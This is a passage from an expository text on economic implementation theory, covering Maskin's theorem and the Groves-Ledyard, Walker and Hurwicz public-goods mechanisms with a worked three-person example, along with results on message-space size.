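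Surplus maximisation does not need this repair, because the argument above compared 9 units only with other feasible quantities. The analysis so far assumes that the set of feasible outcomes is the same in every state, as Maskin and Sjöström do for most of their survey. If the workshop's limit is private, the designer cannot tell in advance which alternatives belong in the lower contour sets.

### When monotonicity is enough

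Maskin (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, proved a partial converse. With three or more people, any goal can be implemented if it is monotonic and satisfies no veto power, which requires that an outcome be desired whenever everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks it at the top.

The proof consists of one mechanism that works for every such goal. Each of the n people announces an outcome, a state, and a whole number from 1 to n. Three rules determine the result:

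1. If everybody announces the same outcome a and the same state θ, and a is desired in θ, the outcome is a.
2. If everybody except one person, j, agrees in this way, j gets the outcome j announced, provided that j would like it no better than a if the state really were θ. Otherwise the outcome is a.
3. In all other cases, the planner adds up the numbers and divides by n, and the remainder picks the person whose announced outcome takes effect.

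Suppose the goal is the Lindahl allocation. If everyone announces the true A's and the Lindahl outcome, rule 1 applies. Anyone who objects can get only outcomes they like no better than the Lindahl outcome, so nobody gains by objecting, and telling the truth is an equilibrium.

The earlier scheme of acting on what at least two people say let a shared lie stand, but here someone can overturn it. If all three announce A's of 10, 4 and 16, the outcome is 3 units with taxes of 12, −6 and 30, which gives person 1 a payoff of 45. Person 1 can object and ask for 4 units at a tax of 16, with the others paying the remaining 32. Somebody with A = 10 would get 8 from this and 9 from the announced outcome, so rule 2 allows the objection. The real person 1 would get 56, and so gains by objecting. No one has a reason to overturn a shared lie only when the announced outcome has not fallen in anyone's ranking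 between the announced state and the true one, and monotonicity then makes that outcome desired in the true state too. For example, if person 1's true value is 40x − 2x² and everyone announces it as 22x − x², the lie survives, but the Lindahl allocation is the same in both states.

If rule 2 or rule 3 applies, everyone except possibly one person can get any outcome they like by announcing something that creates general disagreement and choosing their number so that the remainder points to them. In equilibrium, the outcome must therefore already be the favourite of each of these people, and the no-veto-power condition implies that it is desired. So every equilibrium outcome is desired, whichever rule applies.

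In an economy with three or more people and a divisible private good such as money, the second condition holds automatically. No two people can both rank the same outcome at the top, because each would prefer to have a little more of the money, so no outcome is ranked at the top by all but one person. If taxes can be of any size, as in the three-person example, nobody has a favourite outcome, so rules 2 and 3 have no equilibria. Monotonicity alone then determines what can be implemented. Without money, the second condition is more restrictive. If two of three neighbours like 8 hours of lamplight best, a goal that satisfies the condition must allow 8 hours, however much the third wants 14.

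This mechanism is useful for proving existence, but nobody would build it. Each person has to announce everyone's preferences, and the users of a network don't know one another's. Tatsuyoshi Saijo showed in 1988 that each person need only announce their own preferences and those of one neighbour, but that is still more than a phone can measure. Maskin and Sjöström say that such mechanisms are not meant to be realistic. Rule 3 is also artificial, and Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues showed in 2022 how to do without it, using finitely many messages and small payments that nobody makes in equilibrium.

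### Exact conditions

With three or more people, no veto power and monotonicity are together sufficient for implementation, but no veto power isn't necessary. For example, the goal of accepting any outcome that everyone likes at least as well as the status quo fails the no veto power condition, because an outcome that leaves one person worse off than the status quo may be everyone else's favourite. This goal can still be implemented with three or more people. Monotonicity alone, however, isn't always sufficient.

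In *Nash Implementation*, Moore and Repullo (1990) found a necessary and sufficient condition for implementing a goal in Nash equilibrium. They work out which outcomes a mechanism must keep each person from reaching. Maskin and Sjöström recount an example of Maskin's with three voters and three options, a, b and c. The option that a majority prefers between a and b wins, and c also wins if all three voters rank it first.

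Suppose person 1 ranks the options b, a, c, and the other two people prefer a to b, so that a should win. At the equilibrium that leads to a, person 1 must not be able to get b by changing strategy. The mechanism must also prevent person 1 from getting c this way, even though person 1 likes c less than a. If it didn't, it would fail in another state, where person 1 ranks the options b, c, a and the other two rank c first. There person 1 could make the same change of strategy to get c, and nobody would then want to change strategy again. So c would be an equilibrium outcome, although it should win only if everybody ranks it first.

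Maskin and Sjöström call such outcomes awkward. The designer removes them from each person's lower contour set and applies the monotonicity test to what is left. This makes the test stricter, because an inclusion between smaller sets holds more often, so the goal has to keep more outcomes. Removing some outcomes can make others awkward, so a procedure Sjöström published in 1991 repeats the removal until nothing changes. The three-voter rule and the status quo rule both pass. The status quo rule has no awkward outcomes, because the status quo is always in each person's lower contour set and anything they would choose over it is acceptable to them. Savva and colleagues summarize Moore and Repullo's condition as a stronger version of monotonicity combined with weaker versions of no veto power and unanimity. Unanimity requires that an outcome everybody ranks first be desired.

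Danilov's *Implementation via Nash Equilibria* (1992) gives a more compact condition, essential monotonicity. An outcome c in person i's lower contour set Lᵢ(a, θ) is essential if there is some state in which c is desired and everything person i likes no better than c also lies in Lᵢ(a, θ). The condition requires that a desired outcome a stay desired in a new state if everyone still likes a at least as much as the essential outcomes in their original lower contour set. Takehiko Yamato showed that with three or more people this condition is sufficient in any setting, but it is necessary only if the range of possible preferences is large enough. The choice between these conditions doesn't matter for the three-person example, because with money there are no awkward outcomes.

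Lotteries offer another way to drop no veto power. Benoît and Ok (2008), in *Nash implementation without no-veto power*, show that with three or more people, monotonicity is necessary and sufficient if the mechanism may use lotteries or awards, but only away from equilibrium. Xiong (2022), in *Nash implementation by stochastic mechanisms*, objects that the result for lotteries rests on assumptions about preferences that amount to imposing no veto power on the lotteries themselves. Without those assumptions, Xiong finds an exact condition for goals with one outcome per state. It differs from monotonicity only when the desired outcome is the worst possible one for some person, and in some of those cases the mechanism must give that person no influence over the outcome.

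### Two people

When there are only two people and one announces state θ while the other announces θ′, rule 2 cannot be applied because the planner can't tell who is lying. The mechanism needs an outcome for this disagreement that gives neither person a reason to lie. If the true state is θ′, the person announcing θ must like this outcome no better than the one desired in θ′. If the true state is θ, the person announcing θ′ must like it no better than the one desired in θ. This is easy with money, because the planner can fine both people heavily.

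Without money, implementing a goal may be impossible. Hurwicz and David Schmeidler, and independently Maskin, proved that if two people may have any strict ranking of outcomes, and the goal never picks an outcome when both prefer another, only a dictatorship can be implemented. For any outcome a, one of the two must be able to reach a whatever message the other sends. If neither could, there would be a pair of messages, leading to some other outcome x, from which neither person could reach a by changing only their own message. That pair would be an equilibrium when both rank a first and x second, even though both prefer a. The person who can always reach a must also be able to always reach any other outcome b. Otherwise the other person could always reach b, and there would be no equilibrium when the first person's favourite is a and the other's is b, because each could insist on their own.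 So one person can reach every outcome whatever the other does, which makes that person a dictator.

Monotonicity is a separate obstacle. Palfrey (1995), in a survey also called *Implementation Theory*, gives the example of King Solomon, who must award a baby to its true mother when two women claim it. The impostor would rather see the baby cut in half than lose it to the other woman, while the true mother would rather give it up. Suppose the first woman is the mother, so Solomon should give her the baby. If the second woman is the mother instead, the first woman still ranks that outcome highest, and the second now prefers it to cutting the baby in half. Monotonicity therefore requires Solomon to give the baby to the first woman even when the second is the mother.

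In a recent example, two people must choose a point between 0 and 1, such as a policy or the site of a shared facility, with no payments between them. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, measure each person's satisfaction with a point by the share of all points that they like no better than that one. Their compromise is the point that maximises the satisfaction of the less satisfied person. If the two ideal points are 0 and 1 and each person prefers points closer to their own ideal, the compromise is ½, which gives each a satisfaction of ½.

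If person 2's ideal moves from 1 to ½, the midpoint becomes person 2's favourite while person 1's ranking is unchanged, so monotonicity requires ½ to remain the compromise. But person 2 is now fully satisfied at ½ and person 1 only half satisfied, so the compromise moves to ⅓, where both have a satisfaction of ⅔. As with equal division of the surplus, the goal fails because somebody who comes to like an outcome more has to give something up in return. Echenique and Núñez also prove that if the mechanism is continuous, meaning that small changes in messages make only small changes in the outcome, no Pareto optimal goal on this line except a dictatorship can be implemented in Nash equilibrium.

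Their own solution lets people move in turn. Person 1 offers a set of points. Person 2 either picks one of them or rejects the offer and proposes another set, at least as large, from which person 1 must pick. If person 1's ideal is 0 and person 2's is 1, person 1 offers everything from 0 to ½, and person 2 picks ½. Rejecting would not help person 2, because any set covering at least half the line contains a point at ½ or lower, and person 1 would pick it. The solution concept is subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every move must be a best reply from then on, so nobody can rely on threats they would not carry out.

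Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, conclude that if there is at least one private good, sequential rules of this kind can implement almost any goal, monotonic or not, in at most three stages. They could then implement equal division of the surplus, but only if the participants can foresee one another's later moves, which requires knowing one another's preferences. Philippe Aghion and colleagues have criticised subgame-perfect implementation for relying on this knowledge. A phone that has data only on its own reception can't predict what another phone would do at the next stage.

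## Writing the rules so that self-interest leads to the optimum

Maskin's general mechanism requires far more information than is needed when people can pay one another. In that case, one number from each person is enough to reach the optimum. A designer can find such rules by starting from the Samuelson condition, under which people's marginal values add up to the cost of a unit, and looking for taxes that make each person's best choice supply one term of that sum.

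In the simplest rules, each person i sends a number mᵢ, the amount they want to add to what the others have asked for. The group gets the total, x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃. A number can be negative, since someone may want less than the others' total.

### A price and a penalty

A designer can write any tax for such a mechanism in the form

tᵢ = qᵢx + gᵢ.

Here qᵢ is a personal price per unit that depends only on the other people's messages, and gᵢ is everything else, usually a penalty or a rebate. Any payment rule can be written in this form, because gᵢ can include any remaining terms.

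If person i raises mᵢ slightly, x rises by the same amount. Person i gains the marginal value, written vᵢ′(x), and pays the price qᵢ plus the marginal penalty gᵢ′, which is the rate at which gᵢ grows as mᵢ grows. At an equilibrium nobody gains by moving in either direction, so for each person

vᵢ′(x) = qᵢ + gᵢ′.

Adding the three equations gives the sum of the marginal values, which should be 12. It will be 12 at every equilibrium if the personal prices always add up to 12 and the marginal penalties add up to zero. The taxes add up to 12x plus the penalties, so for the taxes to cover the cost exactly, the penalties must also add up to zero at equilibrium.

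*The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* proves that, when prices add up to the cost, these two requirements on the penalties are necessary and sufficient for every equilibrium to be Pareto optimal. The proof covers rules in which each person can always raise or lower the quantity.

The same bookkeeping shows why the collection box fails. There, person i pays 12mᵢ, so at a price of 4 the leftover part is 12mᵢ − 4x, which grows by 8 for each unit person i adds. The three marginal penalties add up to 24 instead of zero, so if all three people are buying, their marginal values add up to 36. When every A was 22, 66 − 6x = 36, which gives the 5 units found earlier.

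The scheme of reported A's fails for a different reason. Its prices add up to 12, but each person can influence their own price, and asking for another unit raises that price by 4 on all x units. The three people's marginal charges therefore add up to 12 + 12x instead of 12, and solving 66 − 6x = 12 + 12x gives the 3 units found earlier.

A person's own messages must not affect their personal price. Otherwise people ask for less than they want in order to keep that price down, as a large buyer does in a market. If the price depends only on the messages others send, people do best by asking for the quantity they want at that price. Lindahl assumed that people would behave this way.

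### Fixed cost shares

The easiest way to meet every requirement is to charge each person 4 per unit with no penalty. Each person then wants the quantity at which their marginal value is 4:

- Person 1: 22 − 2x = 4, so x = 9.
- Person 2: 16 − 2x = 4, so x = 6.
- Person 3: 28 − 2x = 4, so x = 12.

Each person can choose a message that brings the total to their own favourite, whatever the others ask for. No total is the favourite of all three, so there is no equilibrium. If all messages start at zero and the three take turns, their messages are 9, −3 and 6 after one round, 6, −6 and 12 after the next, and 3, −9 and 18 after that.

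Banning negative messages would produce an equilibrium, but an inefficient one. Person 3 would ask for 12 units, and persons 1 and 2 would ask for none because they would like to take units away and can't. The surplus would be 216 instead of 243. The argument from marginal values fails here because persons 1 and 2 are already at the lower limit of zero, so their wish to go lower has no effect.

Fixed shares would work if the planner set them at the Lindahl prices of 4, −2 and 10, but the planner doesn't know those prices. The rules must instead use people's messages to bring their wishes into line, either through the penalty, as Groves and Ledyard do, or through the price, as Walker does.

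### Adjusting the penalty

Groves and Ledyard keep the fixed shares and add a charge for standing out. Write μᵢ for the average of the other two people's messages and mⱼ and mₖ for the messages themselves. For three people with equal shares, the tax is

tᵢ = 4x + (γ/2) [⅔(mᵢ − μᵢ)² − ½(mⱼ − mₖ)²],

where γ is a positive weight that the designer chooses. (With n people, the ⅔ becomes (n − 1)/n, and the last term becomes the sample variance of the others' messages.) With a weight of 6 this is

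tᵢ = 4x + 2(mᵢ − μᵢ)² − 1.5(mⱼ − mₖ)².

Person i pays a third of the cost plus a penalty that grows as their message mᵢ moves away from the others' average μᵢ, and gets back a rebate that depends on how far apart the other two messages are. The marginal penalties, 4(mᵢ − μᵢ), add up to zero for any messages because the three averages have the same total as the three messages. Total penalties also always equal total rebates, so the taxes cover the cost exactly.

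Since μᵢ is (x − mᵢ)/2, the marginal penalty equals 6mᵢ − 2x, and the equations for the three people are:

- Person 1: 22 − 2x = 4 + 6m₁ − 2x, so m₁ = 3.
- Person 2: 16 − 2x = 4 + 6m₂ − 2x, so m₂ = 2.
- Person 3: 28 − 2x = 4 + 6m₃ − 2x, so m₃ = 4.

The total is 9 units.

| Person | Message | Cost share | Penalty | Rebate | Tax | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 36 | 0 | 6 | 30 | 87 |
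| 2 | 2 | 36 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 39 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 36 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 39 | 132 |
| Total | 9 | 108 | 9 | 9 | 108 | 243 |

At a flat price of 4, person 3 wanted 12 units. Under this rule, the marginal cost to person 3 of going beyond 9 units is the price of 4 plus a marginal penalty of 6. The total of 10 equals the marginal value of the good to them at that point.

The rule here is identical to the pivot mechanism with Groves and Loeb's rebates. Groves and Ledyard interpret each message as shorthand for a value function. With a weight of 6, the message mᵢ stands for (6mᵢ + 4)x − x², so messages of 3, 2 and 4 stand for A's of 22, 16 and 28. The penalty is the pivot tax, and the rebate is Groves and Loeb's. This equivalence explains why the quantity dropped out of all three equations. Each person has a dominant strategy here, since their best message is the same whatever the others send.

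Groves and Ledyard's rule, unlike Groves and Loeb's scheme, doesn't require the planner to know the shape of everybody's value function. Suppose person 1's value is really 40x − 2x², which curves more sharply than the rule presumes. Person 1's equation becomes 40 − 4x = 4 + 6m₁ − 2x, or m₁ = 6 − x/3. The best message now depends on the total, so person 1 has no dominant strategy. But messages of 3, 2 and 4 still solve all three equations, and 9 units is still the optimum. Person 1's message still stands for 22x − x². That function misstates person 1's values but gives the right marginal value at 9 units, which is all the Samuelson condition requires.

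Groves and Ledyard prove that equilibria are also optimal in an economy with many private goods traded on ordinary markets and without quasi-linear utility. They assume convex preferences, meaning roughly that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes. The corresponding theorem for private goods alone holds under weaker assumptions. Convexity is needed here because the tax is curved, so a person could be at the best point they can afford and yet prefer some other point at the marginal price they face there.

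The weight γ has no effect on the quantity, but it does change who pays. In equilibrium, person i sends

mᵢ = x/3 + (vᵢ′(x) − 4)/γ.

| Weight γ | Messages | Taxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, −3, 9 | 0, 54, 54 |
| 6 | 3, 2, 4 | 30, 39, 39 |
| 12 | 3, 2.5, 3.5 | 33, 37.5, 37.5 |

As the weight grows, the taxes approach equal shares of 36. With a weight of ½, person 2 would pay 72 for units worth 63, so the rule can leave people worse off than if they had stayed out.

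In equilibrium, each person faces their Lindahl price at the margin, so the three would pay 4, −2 and 10 per unit for a little more of the good. But none of their total taxes equals the Lindahl tax, which charges that price on every unit. Person 2, for example, would owe less if the quantity rose slightly, but still owes 39, whereas the Lindahl tax would pay them 18.

### Adjusting the price

Walker (1981), in *A Simple Incentive Compatible Scheme for Attaining Lindahl Allocations*, removed the penalty and let the messages set the prices. For the three-person example, the prices per unit are:

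- Person 1: q₁ = 4 + m₃ − m₂
- Person 2: q₂ = 4 + m₁ − m₃
- Person 3: q₃ = 4 + m₂ − m₁

Each message appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the prices always add up to 12. No message appears in its sender's own price.

Each person sets marginal value equal to price. The three equations add up to the Samuelson condition, so x = 9 and the prices must be 4, −2 and 10. Then m₃ − m₂ = 0, m₁ − m₃ = −6 and m₂ − m₁ = 6, so m₂ and m₃ are equal and m₁ is 6 lower. Since the messages add up to 9, they must be −1, 5 and 5.

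| Person | Message | Price | Tax | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 4 + 5 − 5 = 4 | 36 | 81 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 − 1 − 5 = −2 | −18 | 81 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 | 90 | 81 |
| Total | 9 | 12 | 108 | 243 |

To check that this is an equilibrium, take person 3. The others ask for 4 units in total, and person 3's price is 10. Person 3's payoff from x units is 28x − x² − 10x = 18x − x², which is largest at 9 units, so person 3 asks for the remaining 5.

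Person 1 sends a negative number even though 9 units are worth 117 to them. Under this rule, people choose their messages to bring the total to the level they want, not to report how much they value the good. Each message also moves the two neighbours' prices in opposite directions, which doesn't matter to the sender because neither price is their own.

A designer can also multiply the differences between messages by a constant. With a constant of 6, the equilibrium messages are 7/3, 10/3 and 10/3. The prices and taxes stay the same, so the constant, unlike γ in Groves and Ledyard's rule, doesn't affect who pays.

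### Why Lindahl taxes leave no room for a penalty

Groves and Ledyard's rule misses the Lindahl taxes for a general reason, which Healy and Mathevet (2012), in *Designing stable mechanisms for economic environments*, worked out. Hold the others' messages fixed. By varying their own message, a person can then choose among quantities x, each with its own tax T(x). At an equilibrium, the person's marginal value equals the slope of this curve, T′(x). In a Lindahl allocation, the tax is marginal value times quantity. So wherever the person ends up, a rule that reaches Lindahl allocations must satisfy

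T(x) = x T′(x).

If preferences can vary widely enough, every point on the curve is an equilibrium for someone, so the equation must hold at every x. The average price T(x)/x is then constant, because its derivative, (xT′ − T)/x², is zero. The curve must therefore be a straight line through the origin, with a fixed price per unit and no penalty.

Under Groves and Ledyard's rule with a weight of 6, when the others send 2 and 4, person 1's tax for x units is T(x) = 4x + 2(x − 9)² − 6. At 9 units, the slope is 4 and the tax is 30. Walker's rule gives person 1 the line T(x) = 4x, which has the same slope but a tax of 36 at 9 units.

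Healy and Mathevet's theorem applies when each person sends one number, the rules are smooth, and each person can always change the quantity. They also prove the converse, that any such rule with straight-line taxes and prices that add up to the cost has only Lindahl allocations as equilibrium outcomes. It has all of them if the messages can produce every Lindahl allocation that might be needed.

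A designer who only wants the right quantity is free to combine Walker's prices and Groves and Ledyard's penalty in the same tax. The equilibria will still be optimal, because the requirements on prices and penalties are all sums. *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* studies this combination as a way to make fewer people lose by taking part. If the penalty and the differences in Walker's prices both have a weight of 6, the messages in the example are 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and the taxes are 63.75, −19.5 and 63.75. The quantity is still 9, but person 1 pays far more than under either rule alone.

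### Naming a price as well as a quantity

Hurwicz's scheme, from *Outcome Functions Yielding Walrasian and Lindahl Allocations at Nash Equilibrium Points* (1979), reaches the same allocation with two numbers per person. In the form economists usually give it for a single public good, person i names a quantity aᵢ and a price pᵢ, which cannot be negative. The group gets the average of the three quantities. Person 1's tax is

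t₁ = (4 + p₂ − p₃)x + p₁(a₁ − a₂)² − p₂(a₂ − a₃)²,

and the other two taxes follow the same pattern around the circle from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. The personal prices add up to 12 for any messages. Each penalty that one person pays goes to a neighbour as a rebate, so the penalties always add up to zero.

Person 1's own price p₁ appears in person 1's tax only as a multiplier on the penalty for disagreeing with person 2 about the quantity. If a₁ and a₂ differ, person 1 pays less tax by lowering p₁ to zero. So at an equilibrium either p₁ is zero or a₁ equals a₂, and in both cases the penalty and its slope are zero. Person 1's marginal value then equals 4 + p₂ − p₃, a price that the other two set. The same holds for everyone else, so the outcome is the Lindahl allocation.

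In one equilibrium of the example, everybody names 9 units, and the three people name prices of 6, 0 and 0. Their personal prices are then 4 + 0 − 0 = 4, 4 + 0 − 6 = −2 and 4 + 6 − 0 = 10. Adding the same amount to all three named prices gives another equilibrium with the same outcome.

Oddly, nobody in this scheme has a stake in the price they name. At the equilibrium, person 1 pays 36 whether p₁ is 6 or 5, so 6 is a best reply only in the weak sense that no other number would be better for person 1. But if p₁ were 5, person 2 would want 8.5 units and person 3 would want 9.5, and this would no longer be an equilibrium.

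Walker's rule uses one number for both purposes. Later designers returned to two numbers to help messages converge. In a rule by Healy and Mathevet, each person requests a quantity and guesses the next person's request. A person's price rises with their neighbour's guess about their request, so in equilibrium, where guesses are right, people who request more pay more per unit. People still can't control their own price, because the neighbour makes the guess. The rule also penalises wrong guesses, and these penalties disappear at equilibrium, as Hurwicz's do.

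### Whether an equilibrium exists

These optimality results apply only at an equilibrium, and a rule with no equilibria satisfies them trivially, so the existence of an equilibrium must be proved separately. For example, Groves and Ledyard's theorem covers the case γ = 0, where cost shares are fixed, but they call that rule "essentially vacuous" because people will rarely all want the same quantity at shares fixed in advance.

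With quasi-linear utility and unlimited money, the proof consists of solving the equations, as in the example. Because valuations are concave, a message that solves a person's equation is their best reply. Under Groves and Ledyard's rule, the formula for mᵢ always gives one number per person, and these numbers add up to the optimal quantity. The formula also shows how fixed shares fail. With a weight of 0.1, the messages are 3, −57 and 63, and as the weight approaches zero, the messages of persons 2 and 3 move apart without limit. Walker showed that, under his own rule, the price equations and the requirement that the messages add up to the optimum always have a joint solution.

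It is harder to prove that an equilibrium exists when people have limited money. Suppose persons 1 and 3 have plenty, but person 2 has only 30 to spend and cannot borrow. Under Groves and Ledyard's rule with a weight of 6, persons 1 and 3 send the messages 3 and 4 whatever person 2 does. Person 2's cheapest message is then 2.5, which costs 38.5, so person 2 can't afford any message and there is no equilibrium. A Lindahl allocation still exists, and it would give person 2 18.

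In *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, Groves and Ledyard (1980) illustrate what they call the bankruptcy problem with an example in which everyone but one person would spend any amount on the public good, and the remaining person doesn't care about it. That person pays a share of a very large bill, plus a penalty for being different, which reduces everyone else's taxes. Hurwicz's and Walker's mechanisms avoid the problem because they have an equilibrium whenever a Lindahl allocation exists.

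Groves and Ledyard prove that an equilibrium exists for three or more people under two sets of assumptions. The standard set is close to the one that guarantees a Lindahl allocation. Under it, preferences are continuous and convex, people always want more private goods, everyone starts with more than the minimum they need, production has no increasing returns, and anyone can dispose of what they don't want.

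The additional assumptions deal with bankruptcy. It must be technically possible to produce more of every public good than the economy could make if it left people enough private goods. And if an allocation puts nearly everything into public goods, everyone must prefer some feasible allocation with less of them. The weight γ determines what counts as nearly everything, and a larger γ makes this assumption easier to satisfy.

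The proof first changes the rules for anyone who goes bankrupt. That person picks whatever costs least, and the solvent people cover the shortfall. A fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that certain mappings send some point to itself, shows that the modified economy has an equilibrium. Groves and Ledyard then use the additional assumptions to show that nobody is bankrupt in that equilibrium, so the special rules never apply and it is also an equilibrium of the original mechanism.

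In the theorem, each person's cost share is also proportional to their wealth above the minimum they need. This would fix the problem in the example. If the three people had 135, 30 and 135 to spend, person 2's share would be a tenth of the cost, or 1.2 per unit. With a weight of 6, the equilibrium would again have 9 units, and person 2's tax would be about 10.6. Fixed shares that ignore wealth also work if everyone can afford their share of any Pareto optimal quantity with some margin. Either way, the designer has to know something about what people can pay. Groves and Ledyard treat endowments as data that a government could observe.

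Unequal wealth also matters for fairness, since the mechanism decides who pays as well as how much the group gets. Groves and Ledyard proved in 1977 that their rule can support any Pareto optimal allocation if the government first redistributes what people own. With a weight of 6, for example, moving 6 from person 1 and 51 from person 3 to person 2 would leave each with the Lindahl payoff of 81. But the planner would need to know all three values of A to calculate those transfers.

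## How much participants must report

Walker's rule and Groves and Ledyard's rule require one number from each person, and Hurwicz's requires two. In Maskin's general mechanism, each person reports everyone's preferences. If the planner doesn't know the shape of people's value functions, each report is a set of whole curves. No fixed-length list of numbers can describe every possible curve, so the message space has infinite dimension.

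Long messages take time and money, and they can defeat the purpose of a rule. Mount and Reiter (1974), in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, give the example of an American law that let the government recover excess profits on defence contracts. To judge what profit was proper, the board would have had to study each contractor's technology and compare it with other firms'. A board without the staff for that will use a simpler test, and so carry out a different policy from the one Congress intended.

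### What it takes to find the optimum

Suppose that everyone is honest and that someone who knows everything announces a message. Each person accepts or rejects it by looking only at their own preferences. If all accept, the message must prove to an outsider that the outcome is right. No real exchange can be shorter than the shortest such message, because the record of the exchange could serve as the announcement.

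The message usually has to contain more than the outcome. Suppose a lamp should be built only if both of two neighbours want it. There are two outcomes, but Mount and Reiter show that a case like this needs three messages: "both want it", "the first doesn't" and "the second doesn't". "No lamp" alone isn't enough, because a neighbour who wants the lamp has to accept that message in case the other is against it. If both wanted the lamp, they would then both accept "no lamp".

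The same thing happens in the three-person example, where the optimal quantity is a single number. If the announcement were just "9 units", person 1 with A = 22 and person 2 with A = 16 would have to accept it, because 9 is optimal when person 3 has A = 28. A person 3 with A = 22 would also have to accept it, because 9 is optimal when all three A's are 22. But if the A's are 22, 16 and 22, everybody accepts 9 even though the optimum is 8.

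Mount and Reiter call the general principle the crossing condition. If one message fits two states, it must also fit any state in which some people have their preferences from the first and the rest have theirs from the second. In the example, changing one person's A changes the optimal quantity, so no two states can share a message. With three unknown A's, the message must therefore contain three numbers.

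Three numbers are also enough. The announcement can give the quantity and two of the three personal prices, since the three must sum to 12. Each person checks that their marginal value at that quantity equals their price. This works for any concave value functions, because the quantity at which marginal value equals price is then always the best one at that price.

Sato (1981), in *On the informational size of message spaces for resource allocation processes*, proved that with public goods, any process that respects privacy in this sense and reaches Lindahl allocations needs at least one number per person. Walker's rule uses exactly one, which is one reason *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* gives for preferring one-number rules.

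Mount and Reiter's own theorem is about private goods. When n people trade l goods in a competitive market, the message consists of l − 1 relative prices and (n − 1)(l − 1) trades, or n(l − 1) numbers in total (12 for three people and five goods). Mount and Reiter prove that no process that respects privacy and always reaches a Pareto optimal allocation can use a smaller message space, provided that it treats everyone's starting point without bias and meets some continuity conditions. Hurwicz independently reached the same bound in work published in 1977.

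The proof again uses the crossing condition. Suppose two economies have the same equilibrium trades but different prices, and a process uses the same message for both. If one person from the second economy replaces their counterpart in the first, the crossing condition implies that the message is still an equilibrium, so the trades stay the same. But this person values the goods at different relative rates from everyone else, so some gains from trade remain and the allocation isn't Pareto optimal. The process must therefore use different messages for economies with different market prices or trades.

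### Packing two numbers into one

These counts are meaningful only if people cannot encode several numbers in one. Someone who wants to send 0.2999 and 0.5555 could interleave the digits and send 0.25959595, and the receiver could easily recover both numbers. With unlimited digits, a single number could carry any amount of information.

Combining two numbers into one by alternating their digits is not continuous. If the second number is 0.5555 and the first rises from 0.2999 to 0.3000, the message jumps from 0.25959595 to 0.35050505. Mount and Reiter therefore require that, near any state, people can choose their messages so that small changes in preferences lead to small changes in the message. Under this condition, one number cannot replace two. Alternating digits would also not shorten messages in practice, since the combined number needs twice as many digits.

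Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, compared several definitions of size and found that the market is the most economical process under some but not others. Walker argued that the market is the most economical under the most appealing definition.

### What incentives add

Segal (2010), in *Nash implementation with little communication*, explains why the lower bounds on what honest people must report also apply to selfish ones. If someone announces a Nash equilibrium of a mechanism, each person can tell from their own preferences alone whether they would gain by changing their message. The equilibrium messages therefore prove that the outcome is right, so a Nash mechanism can't use fewer numbers than the shortest such proof.

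It may need more. Reiter and Reichelstein found that in general a mechanism needs a larger message space to make the right messages a Nash equilibrium than it would need if everyone were honest. For the competitive allocation of l goods among n people, the smallest dimension is roughly

n(l − 1) + l/(n − 1),

and they constructed a mechanism of that size. The first term is Mount and Reiter's bound, so the second is what selfishness adds.

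Participants must report extra numbers because people will take prices as given only if the others' messages determine the prices they face. For a rough count, suppose there are 11 goods and therefore 10 relative prices. If three people share the job of reporting the prices, any two must be able to supply all 10, so each has to report 5. That makes 15 numbers instead of 10, on top of the 20 needed for the trades. With 101 people, any 100 must be able to supply the 10 prices, which adds only about a tenth of a number to a total of 1,010.

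For a public good paid for at Lindahl prices, giving participants the right incentives doesn't require them to report more. In Walker's rule, each message helps set two other people's prices as well as the quantity, so three participants need to report only one number each. But a rule that reaches Lindahl allocations with one number per person can't also guarantee that people who adjust their messages will converge to an equilibrium.

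### Cutting down Maskin's mechanism

General mechanisms use far more numbers than this, and several economists have tried to shorten the messages. *Strategy Space Reduction in Maskin's Theorem* (Saijo, 1988) still has each person name an outcome and a whole number, but they report only their own preferences and those of the next person in a circle, so each person's preferences are reported twice. The named outcome no longer has to be desirable given the reported preferences. The theorem still covers the same goals as Maskin's, for any number of possible outcomes.

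Segal shortened the messages differently, by replacing preferences with prices. Two people describe the outcome and the set of alternatives that each participant could have had instead. For a Lindahl allocation, these sets are given by personal prices. Everyone also names an outcome and a whole number. Segal proves that, for a large class of monotonic goals that satisfy no veto power, the messages need at most twice the dimension that would be enough if everyone were honest, plus one full outcome per person.

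The table shows how many numbers participants send in total when the goal is the Lindahl allocation and the planner knows that each participant's value has the form Aᵢx − x². It takes n numbers to specify an outcome here, the quantity and all but one of the taxes. The totals leave out the whole numbers that some mechanisms use to settle disagreements, since these take only a few digits.

| Mechanism | 3 people | 100 people | If the shape of values is unknown |
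|---|---|---|---|
| Maskin | 18 | 20,000 | infinite |
| Saijo | 15 | 10,200 | infinite |
| Segal, one stage | 15 | 10,200 | no change |
| Hurwicz | 6 | 200 | no change |
| Walker | 3 | 100 | no change |

All the finite entries in the last column depend on concavity. Suppose instead that people are dividing a good and the planner knows only that having more never makes anyone worse off. A person might value the first few units at almost nothing and the next one very highly, so a marginal price is no longer enough to prove that the division is efficient. The message must include a price for every possible quantity, and Xavier Calsamiglia showed in 1977 that this takes infinitely many numbers.

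Segal avoids this with a multistage rule. Three people name an outcome, and anyone may challenge it by naming another. The others then say which people could have afforded the challenger's alternative. Only the outcome under challenge needs a price, so nobody has to write out the whole price schedule. Any play of the game uses at most 10(n − 1) real numbers for n people, or 20 for three.

This requires participants to know one another's preferences, since they have to judge what each of them would turn down. Segal shows that if people know only their own preferences, rules with several stages need at least as many numbers as the shortest proof, even when everyone is honest. The phones and neighbours with private information therefore cannot achieve this saving.

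### Dividing a fixed capacity with one bid each

Short messages have appealed most to engineers who divide the capacity of a communication link among users. Capacity here is a private good, since what one user gets is lost to the others. In 1997 Frank Kelly proposed a simple rule: each user submits a bid, pays it, and receives a share of the capacity in proportion to it. If the bids add up to W and the capacity is C, everyone in effect pays the same price, W/C per unit.

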